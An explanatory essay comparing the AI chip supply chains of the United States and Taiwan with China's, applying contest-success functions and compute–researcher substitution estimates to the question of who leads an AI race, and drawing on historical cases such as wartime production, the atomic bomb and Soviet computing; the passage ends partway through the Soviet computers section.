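# Chip Manufacturing Capacity and Who Leads a Technology Race: The United States and Taiwan Compared with China

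## How advanced chips are made, and by whom

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, and the United States and Taiwan together make far more of the advanced ones than China does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates from a model of memory supplies that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. Many people infer from this lead that whoever can make more of such a scarce and decisive input should win the AI race.

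Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that chips can perform. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Every such chip depends on companies in several countries, and China is much closer to its rivals at some stages of production than at others.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell, one of the two chip generations that make up most of the company's shipments in 2026, is an example of how advanced chips are made. Engineers first decide what circuits the chip needs and lay out its billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. American companies dominate this design work. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a study by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), names Nvidia as the leading designer, alongside AMD and Broadcom, which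 develops chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry for Blackwell is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC pioneered this business in 1987 and has never sold a chip under its own name, so Nvidia and AMD, which compete with each other, can both give it their designs without helping a competitor. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

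The factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc that is 12 inches across for advanced chips. Machines build the circuit in layers. For each layer, they deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating, etch the pattern into the film and polish the surface flat. An advanced chip needs dozens of these rounds and spends months in the fab. The finished wafer holds many copies of the circuit, and a saw cuts it into pieces called dies.

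Lithography, the step that projects the pattern onto the silicon, limits how fine the circuit can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print in one exposure a layer that older machines need several exposures to print. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and export rules bar it from selling them to China. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by using repeated exposures, but Epoch AI notes that this slows production, raises costs and adds risk. Other chipmaking machines come largely from American firms such as Applied Materials and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. Japanese companies also supply much of the blank silicon and light-sensitive chemicals.

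Engineers call each generation of chipmaking a process node and give it a name such as 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, but the names no longer measure anything on the chip. Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P process, a 3 nm node, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, and that of the best 7 nm process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 113 million. N3P is therefore about twice as dense, though it would be more than five times as dense if the node names were actual lengths.

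Many of the dies on a wafer do not work, because a speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin one. The yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less evenly across the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and yield drops exponentially as the die grows. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Suppose a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre (a figure chosen only for illustration). A die of 400 square millimetres then has a yield of about 45%, and one of 665 square millimetres about 26%. Huawei's best chip of 2025 had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its 2026 chip has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the smaller dies.

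A logic die does the arithmetic but can hold only a little of the data it works on. The rest sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's advanced HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same compute die, one with HBM and one without. The HBM version moves 4 terabytes of data a second, compared with 1.6 for the other, which probably uses something close to the cheap memory found in phones. The difference matters most while a model is generating an answer, because the chip must then read the model's stored numbers repeatedly.

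Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the memory into one working chip. The parts sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. Packaging has become more important because a single logic die cannot be larger than about 850 square millimetres, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. Designers who want more area must put several dies in one package. Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC also does much of this packaging, which it calls CoWoS. Losses compound at this stage too. If each of ten parts had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, about one package in ten would still fail, and the good dies and expensive memory in it would be lost.

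Server makers then mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks; one of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 of the chips. Some server makers are American brands such as Dell and Super Micro, and others are Taiwanese contract builders such as Foxconn and Quanta. They assemble the servers in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. The buyers are mostly American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the world market for cloud computing, according to figures cited by Carpinelli and colleagues, and most estimates place about half of all data-centre capacity in the United States. Both figures cover ordinary web hosting and storage as well as AI.

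### The Chinese counterparts

China has a company of its own at nearly every stage.

| Stage | United States, Taiwan and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment; no EUV |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
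| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu |

Companies in the same row of the table differ in capability, most of all in lithography and memory. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. It also found that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing too little HBM at the start of 2026 to equip hundreds of thousands of Huawei's chips.

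Chinese state media are more confident. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a Global Times article, quotes an industry analyst who says the gap with the international frontier "is no longer wide", partly because China now mass-produces lithography equipment. However, the article describes a "dry" machine. Dry machines print coarser patterns than immersion machines, which put a film of water between lens and wafer and which fabs without EUV need for 7 nm chips. Domestic dry machines reduce China's dependence on imported machines for older chips and the less demanding layers of newer ones, but do little to reduce it for the layers that determine how dense an AI chip can be.

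### TSMC and SMIC compared

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. SMIC's revenue in the same quarter was $3.19 billion, which Ma describes as a record. TSMC's revenue was thus almost fifteen times SMIC's.

TSMC and SMIC are much closer in wafer shipments than in revenue. TSMC shipped 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025. KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins* puts SMIC's shipments at about 9.7 million wafers, which SMIC counts in 8-inch equivalents. SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* treats one 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of these, so SMIC shipped the equivalent of about 4.3 million 12-inch wafers, and TSMC shipped about three and a half times as many. TSMC's revenue for the year was $122.4 billion, and SMIC's was $9.3 billion, according to The Standard's *SMICs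 profit surges 39pc last year*. TSMC therefore earned roughly $8,200 per 12-inch wafer and SMIC roughly $2,200, though some of that difference comes from packaging, which TSMC's revenue includes.

Most of the revenue gap between TSMC and SMIC comes from the kinds of chip they make. TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from nodes of 7 nm and below, while SMIC mainly sells older kinds of chip. Even the "AI-related" orders that lifted SMIC's latest quarter were, according to its co-chief executive, for power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, which data centres need but which do not run AI models.

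Wafer totals are therefore a poor guide to AI chip production, including at TSMC. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, relays a Taiwanese press report that TSMC started nearly 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 50,000 to 60,000 at 2 nm in the first half of 2026. These two generations, TSMC's most advanced, account for about one in seven of the 16 to 17 million wafers it expects to ship in 2026, and some of those wafers are used for phone processors. Capacity, meaning what factories could make, also differs from output, the working chips they actually make. TSMC could have processed more than 17 million wafers in 2025 but shipped 15 million, and even shipped wafers include some dies that don't work.

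### Why the United States and Taiwan count as one side

The United States and Taiwan have separate governments and economies, so American trade statistics record a server full of Nvidia chips from Taiwan as an import. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the boom in AI investment during 2025 added much less to American growth than one would expect from the headline spending, because so much of the hardware came from abroad.

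American chip designers have their chips made abroad because they found it better not to own fabs. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and raising yields to a profitable level takes know-how that money alone does not secure. A specialist foundry can spread both over hundreds of customers. Customers headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and Chinese customers for 9%. Nvidia needs a factory that can make its designs, and TSMC needs American orders to keep most of its most advanced capacity in use.

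For a race in AI, it therefore makes sense to ask which side can obtain the chips, and to count the United States and Taiwan as one side. This grouping is a simplification, because it leaves out the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, without which the supply chain would stop. It also treats the chip supply as secure, even though it depends on Taiwan, which is exposed to Chinese attack.

TSMC is moving some production to the United States. Its first fab in Arizona has made 4 nm chips in volume since the end of 2024, and 张 reports that the second will start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. But over the next few years the company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. All seven advanced packaging plants listed in TSMC's 2025 annual report are in Taiwan, and the two announced for the United States were still plans at that point. For some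 years yet, every part of a typical American AI chip except its memory will be made in Taiwan.

### What "winning" may mean

People who say one side will win the AI race can mean quite different outcomes, and chips affect each one differently.

One way to lead is to have the best model first. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and the lag is how long the other side takes to match it. A developer needs a great deal of compute under its own control to train such a model and run the experiments that come before it. A country with little compute overall could in principle keep up by giving most of its chips to one or two developers, so the national total matters less here than how much a single developer can gather.

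Chip output has its most direct effect on a country's ability to run AI at the largest scale. Every answer a model gives and every hour an AI agent works uses more compute, so the amount of work a country's AI systems can do rises with its stock of working chips and the electricity to power them. A country could match its rival's best model within months and still have to ration access to it.

The last is turning AI into economic or military strength, where chips are one input among many. Companies have to reorganise their work around the technology, and armed forces have to build it into weapons and planning. A country with weaker models might do this faster. The evidence is thinnest here. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services sold from new American data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them has. They leave out the effects on productivity and employment,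 which would make up most of economic strength, because they consider those effects too recent to measure.

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over bottlenecks such as advanced chips and the machines that make them can give states power that does not come directly from military superiority. This power rests on the ability to refuse a sale, and a country can have it without making many chips. The Netherlands has some because ASML is based there.

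## Theory: when greater output should win a race

Making more chips than a rival raises a country's chance of leading in AI, but how much it does so depends on how strongly resources decide the race. Economists describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. They use it for wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and patent races. In its most common form, a side with resources a wins against a rival with resources b with probability

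p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m measures how strongly resources decide the outcome. The odds that the side with resources a wins are a/b raised to the power m, so if a and b are equal, each side has a 50% chance whatever m is. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out that multiplying both sides' resources by the same number doesn't change the odds.

Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia and Huawei implies an advantage of at least 25 to 1. If m is 1, a side with 25 times its rival's resources wins about 96% of the time. If m is 0.5, its odds fall to 5 to 1, or an 83% chance of winning. If m is 0.1, its chance is 58%.

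| Resource advantage | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 54% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 10 to 1 | 56% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 25 to 1 | 58% | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |

Two people can therefore agree on every production figure and still disagree about who will win. If m is 1, cutting the leader's advantage from 25:1 to 10:1 lowers its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, while keeping the advantage at 25:1 and cutting m to 0.5 lowers it by about 13.

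### What makes m high or low

Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) showed that when m is 1 or less, each extra unit of resources adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. When m is above 1, each extra unit adds more than the last at first. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, and as m approaches zero, the outcome becomes a matter of chance. *Contest Functions*, a 2012 survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, therefore treats m as a measure of noise, with a lower m meaning that luck plays a larger part.

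Their survey also covers races to invent something, which resemble AI development more than battles do. Suppose companies run experiments, each an independent draw from the same pool of possible designs, and the best design wins. Every experiment is then equally likely to produce the winning design, so a company's chance of winning is its share of all experiments. This is the formula with m = 1, and a side that runs 25 of every 26 experiments wins 96% of the time. In a patent race, where the first working design wins, m is 1 or lower, because each extra dollar speeds up discovery by as much as the previous one or less.

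An m of 1 is a reasonable starting point for AI if more chips let a side run more independent experiments. It is too high if teams on the larger side repeat each other's work, or if the best ideas come from a few people rather than from many trials. The formula also assumes that both sides use their resources equally well. If greater skill triples the smaller side's odds, a 25 to 1 advantage gives the larger side an 89% chance of winning at m = 1, down from 96%, and a 62.5% chance at m = 0.5, down from 83%.

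Recent models of AI races start from a lead in capability or time rather than from resources, so chips matter in them only through the lead they produce. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing countries, the leader's chance of winning depends on its capability lead and on how uncertain the technology is. With no uncertainty, even the smallest lead is enough to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI developers, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning by a fixed factor.

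The two approaches are consistent if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this pattern for an index that combines many AI tests into one score. A side's capability lead then depends on the ratio of its compute to its rival's, and a standard formula for turning that lead into a chance of winning reduces to the contest function above. Here m is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, divided by the uncertainty about what a capability lead is worth. Someone who thinks m is low may believe that more compute adds little capability, or that having the better model has little effect on who wins.

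The ratio is not the only plausible basis for such a formula. Hirshleifer also proposed a version in which the difference between the two sides' resources decides:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here k takes the place of m. With k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, a side with 25 units against 1 has a 72% chance of winning, and a side with 50 against 2 has an 87% chance, although the ratio is the same. Therefore, if both sides' chip output grows at the same rate, the leader's chance rises in this version, whereas it stays constant in the ratio version. Even a side with no resources has some chance of success. Hirshleifer thought the difference version suited contests with imperfect information and places of refuge. Chinese AI developers have something like a refuge in their home market, where the leading American developers do not offer their models.

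The evidence on m for AI has to be indirect, because a single race between two countries provides little data. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers need many contests between the same parties to estimate m, and if there are only two parties, each must have won at least once. Researchers also need to measure effort, which they rarely can. Success affects effort too, because a developer with a good model attracts money for more chips, so its chips are partly a result of its lead. Even in sport, where the data are much better, competing formulas fit them about equally well.

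### Whether researchers can replace chips

The contest function treats resources as a single quantity, but AI research requires both compute and researchers. A country short of chips may be able to compensate with more researchers. How far it can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is above 1, the two are substitutes. A laboratory with few chips can hire more researchers, who choose experiments more carefully and test ideas at small scale first. If σ is below 1, compute and researchers are complements. Ideas still need tests that use a lot of compute, so the extra researchers wait for chips.

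A common formula sets research effort equal to (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where K is compute, L is the number of researchers and r is (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 1 it becomes the square root of K × L. The halves give compute and researchers equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity. The table applies the formula to a side with one twenty-fifth of its rival's compute.

| σ | Research effort, as a share of the rival's, with equal numbers of researchers | Researchers needed to match the rival |
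|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 40% | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 20% | 25 times as many |
| 0.5 | 8% | No number is enough |
| Near 0 | 4% | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the mix of compute and staff chosen by four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix. Under that assumption, a company uses more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and a stronger response implies a higher σ. They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

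A second estimate assumed that research depends on experiments close to the size of a frontier model rather than on raw compute. The result was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make chips and researchers almost perfect complements.

The results differ because frontier models grew so fast. A unit of compute became much cheaper over the period, but the compute needed for one frontier-scale experiment increased so quickly that the experiment's price rose faster than wages. Companies bought more compute per employee throughout, which was a switch to a cheaper input if measured in raw compute, but continued spending on a more expensive one if measured in experiments.

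Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the estimate that is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the assumption may also be far off. The estimate of 2.58 drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. Taking the size of frontier models into account also changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

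Cunningham and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. Economists who model AI and growth tend to assume that inputs are complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets σ at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. However, the values in such models come largely from economy-wide data on capital and labour. Tadepalli's σ also concerns the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips needed for experiments.

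The distinction between chips and researchers is also becoming less clear, because AI systems that run on chips now do some of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a country short of chips will be short of researchers too, whatever the value of σ.

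### Three theories of national leadership

A country that leads in AI research does not necessarily lead in national power, and political scientists disagree about how a technology produces that power.

Leading-sector theories hold that a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industry of its time. The industry earns unusually high profits, which pay for further innovation and military strength. George Modelski and William Thompson traced centuries of world leadership this way in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). Applied to AI chips, the theory predicts that the United States and Taiwan will lead as long as they design and make the best ones, and that China will overtake them only after its companies win the market for advanced chips.

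*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes close to this view. It compares AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age and argues that a nation's power may come to depend on how many chips it has. It reasons that AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, so a country with more chips in effect has a larger workforce. But a country gets this workforce whether it buys the chips or makes them. The paper favours domestic production mainly because the supply from Taiwan is at risk.

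Jeffrey Ding rejects the leading-sector account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country powerful only when industries throughout the economy adopt it, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely and became the stronger economy. The leading country has enough ordinary engineers, and close enough ties between universities and industry, to put the technology to use.

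On this theory, chip output matters only to the extent that it limits how widely companies can use AI. China could lead with fewer and weaker chips if its businesses adopted AI faster. Ding does not assume they will, and has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. AI adoption seems slow so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

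Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks often depend on a few central points, and that a government with legal power over such a chokepoint can cut off its rivals. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. For AI chips, this theory predicts that control over ASML's EUV machines matters more than the number of chips either side makes. The gap in output would then be mostly a result of that control, and should shrink once China can build such machines itself. Using a chokepoint also gives the target a reason to replace it, and China controls chokepoints of its own, such as rare earth refining.

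If China's chip output stays low but its companies adopt AI faster than American ones, leading-sector theory predicts that the United States will stay ahead, while diffusion theory predicts that China will gain ground. Under chokepoint theory, the outcome depends on whether the United States can still cut off something Chinese companies need.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Ding's theory assumes that a technology takes decades to have its full effect. AI could take less time, because better AI systems can help develop the next ones. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguish three such feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI can improve its own software, improve the design of chips, and help produce more chips.

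A feedback loop in software needs no new factories. Each improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then find the next improvement sooner. The chips each side already has would therefore decide the race, and later production would come too late to matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu).

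Such a loop can also stall, because good ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli models two conditions for it to keep accelerating while compute stays fixed. AI systems must take over research tasks quickly enough, and they must become more efficient at the tasks they already do. In each case, doubling research effort must more than double the result. His central estimates are 3.45 doublings for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so the efficiency condition is only just met. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. He warns against treating this figure as a probability, and his model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

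Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that, for it to do so, each extra point on the capability index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high but that the gain per point has been growing.

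Whether a software loop can take off also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu find that a takeoff is plausible if compute and researchers are substitutes and implausible if they are complements. If they are substitutes, a country short of chips can make up for much of the shortage with human researchers today, but a software loop may later multiply the advantage of the side with more chips. If they are complements, the shortage hurts immediately, but rapid progress keeps requiring new chips, which gives the country time to build factories.

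*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes the industrial route, in which AI systems first direct human workers and later control robots that build more robots and factories. Existing chips would be only a starting point, and the advantage would go to the country that could expand its whole industrial base fastest, including power plants, machine makers and suppliers of materials. That could favour a country with a weak chip industry but strong manufacturing, if it can also solve problems that ordinary factories do not, such as EUV lithography.

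Cunningham and colleagues describe a financial version of this loop, in which better models bring in revenue, companies spend it on chips, and the chips help them develop better models. They think this already happens within individual companies, but they expect the economy-wide loop to be slower than the software one. Several of the quantities that determine its strength remain unmeasured. Politics can also slow the loop. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures they cite from The Economist.

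Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the recent growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and more compute accounts for the rest.

### Five conditions for output to decide

Together, these theories suggest that greater chip output should decide a race if five conditions hold, each of which can be checked against evidence.

1. Chips are scarce. Developers must want more than they can get, which shows up as high prices and long waiting times. If chips stand idle for lack of electricity or customers, making more of them adds little.

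2. The rival cannot buy or replace them. A country that makes few chips may still import them, smuggle them or rent them in foreign data centres. It may also get by with more researchers or more efficient software, which is where σ matters.

3. More chips keep paying off. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the capability index. A 25-fold advantage would be worth about 21 points if all of it went into training, more than the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. This may credit compute with too much, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software. For chips that run AI models, the question is whether there is enough useful work for all the extra AI agents.

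4. The results do not leak. Papers, downloadable models, employees who change jobs and outright theft all let a rival benefit from research that it could not have afforded. If it can copy each advance within three months, the leader's extra chips buy a lead of only three months in the best model. They still let the leader run its models on a larger scale.

5. The race ends before the rival can build its own supply. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list keeping a lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American national AI project. They also treat the time a country would need to make its own AI chips as an open research question. Even a very large gap can close within a decade: if the leader's output doubled every year and the rival's tripled, a 25 to 1 advantage would disappear in about eight years.

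## Past races: war production, the atomic bomb, Soviet computers and Japanese memory chips

In four twentieth-century races, one side made much more of something that people at the time considered decisive. The larger producer won the Second World War, built the atomic bomb first and stayed ahead of the Soviet Union in computing. In the fourth race, Japanese companies took over most of the memory chip market in the 1980s, but American companies still led the computing that followed.

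### War production

During the Second World War, the Allies built 370,000 combat aircraft, while Germany, Italy and Japan built 144,000. The Allies also built more than four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns, but had only about 40% more soldiers. These figures come from Harrison's *Why the Rich Won* (2004).

The Allies could build more weapons because their economies were larger. Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998) compares the GDP of the great powers on each side.

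| GDP ratio | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies to Axis | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Soviet Union to Germany | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The Allied figures include the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, although neither was at war with Germany before 1941. When Germany attacked France in 1940, it faced only two great powers, France and Britain. Their combined GDP in 1939 was about 1.2 times that of Germany and Austria. With m = 1, the contest function gives Germany a 46% chance against such opponents, so its victory is not very surprising even if resources matter a lot. Harrison attributes the early Axis successes to surprise, speed and skill in choosing where to attack.

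Economic size does less to explain the Soviet victories. In 1942, after the German invasion, Soviet GDP was only about two thirds of Germany's, yet the Red Army defeated the Germans at Stalingrad that winter. The Soviet Union had moved 44% of its national output from civilian to military use in two years, a bigger shift than any other great power achieved in that time. It also made more weapons than Germany, which Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* attributes to mass production. Soviet factories made a few standard designs in huge numbers, while German firms kept improving their products and made them in small batches until 1942 or 1943. American and British aid also helped.

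In 1938 China's GDP was 1.4 times that of Japan and its colonies, and its population was three times as large, but its economy collapsed under Japanese attack. Harrison explains that a country of poor farmers cannot move many people into armies and factories without running out of food. A large economy therefore helps in a war only if the country can devote enough of it to making weapons.

An advantage in production takes time to affect a war. Germany and Japan planned short campaigns that would end before their enemies' factories mattered, and Harrison thinks they came close to succeeding. Once the German advance failed outside Moscow in late 1941, the war became one of attrition. The Allies could then replace their losses and recover from bad decisions, while Germany and Japan could not. In the west, Britain and the United States built up a three-to-one advantage in men and weapons because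 their troops often lost when numbers were equal.

In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips Payson O'Brien argues instead that Allied air and sea power destroyed factories, fuel and transport, so that much Axis equipment never reached a battlefield. If so, low Axis output was partly a result of Allied success. This probably explains some of the jump in the GDP ratio in 1944 and 1945, when the German and Japanese economies were collapsing. It cannot explain the ratio of 2.4 in 1938, before the fighting in Europe began, and Harrison finds that prewar size and wealth account for most of the differences in wartime production.

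### The atomic bomb

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, according to figures in Popp, de Klerk and Reed's *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026).

Most of the money the United States spent on the atomic bomb went into factories. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee cost $1.2 billion and used almost 1% of all American electricity. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state cost another $390 million. Germany produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, whereas a single American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes. The United States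 could also afford to build three kinds of uranium plant as well as the reactors, so it did not have to guess in advance which method would work.

But Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, so one cannot say that it failed for lack of resources. Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which they consider about as heavy a burden as the Manhattan Project was for the United States. They conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that the country might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a large project by mid-1940.

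In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a convincing account of how an atomic bomb would work. They wrote it within days, and it persuaded the British government to investigate. No German physicist produced an equivalent, so German officials had no basis for a decision. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had, but he agrees that the German state never made the industrial effort. The huge gap in spending thus reflects what the two governments decided as well as what they could afford.

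The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Five days earlier, a CIA report had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the error to an estimate of Soviet uranium supplies that relied on prewar geological surveys. The CIA also knew that a chemical works in East Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of purified calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output could go wrong in a similar way, because it depends on how much memory Huawei can obtain.

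Espionage saved the Soviet Union some time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed on the implosion method, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet programme by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, which gives no calculation for the estimate. Soviet scientists also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, an advantage Steury calls incalculable.

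Intelligence about the atomic bomb was of little use to the Soviet Union until its government committed resources. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a British report on how to build one reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. The scientists first promised a bomb for 1947, but a reactor had to shut down for a year, and the uranium plants delivered nothing suitable for a weapon until 1951. Information from the spy Klaus Fuchs shortened the design work, but Soviet workers still had to build the mines, reactors and plants.

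The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but gained no lasting advantage over the Soviet Union. Holloway says Stalin did not expect an American attack and refused to appear intimidated.

### Soviet computers

Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet industry could not make them in large numbers. In 1970 the Soviet Union produced about 800 computers and the United States about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971).

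The CIA considered the logical design of Soviet computers rather good, but factories assembled them in batches of about 20, with so much handwork that two machines of the same model could not always run the same program. Memory was small, and tape drives and printers often broke down. Factories offered little help after delivery, so customers had to make their own repairs, which made the machines differ even more.

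Soviet officials tried to catch up by copying. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, gave engineers three months to copy a Texas Instruments chip exactly, according to a passage from the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) reproduced in The CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). Soviet designers modeled their main series of large computers on IBM's System/360, partly because they hoped to use its programs.

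The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured how far Soviet computer technology lagged behind American by comparing when similar products first reached customers. The Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors (chips that carry out a computer's instructions), seven to eight in large computers and about ten in magnetic disks. The CIA thought that accounting for quality and quantity would add several years to the lag. Non-communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

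Low output slowed Soviet progress. The CIA report notes that major American chipmakers credited much of their high yields to large production runs, which helped engineers quickly find the manufacturing steps that ruined the most chips. At a factory that made few chips, finding those steps took longer, so yields stayed low.

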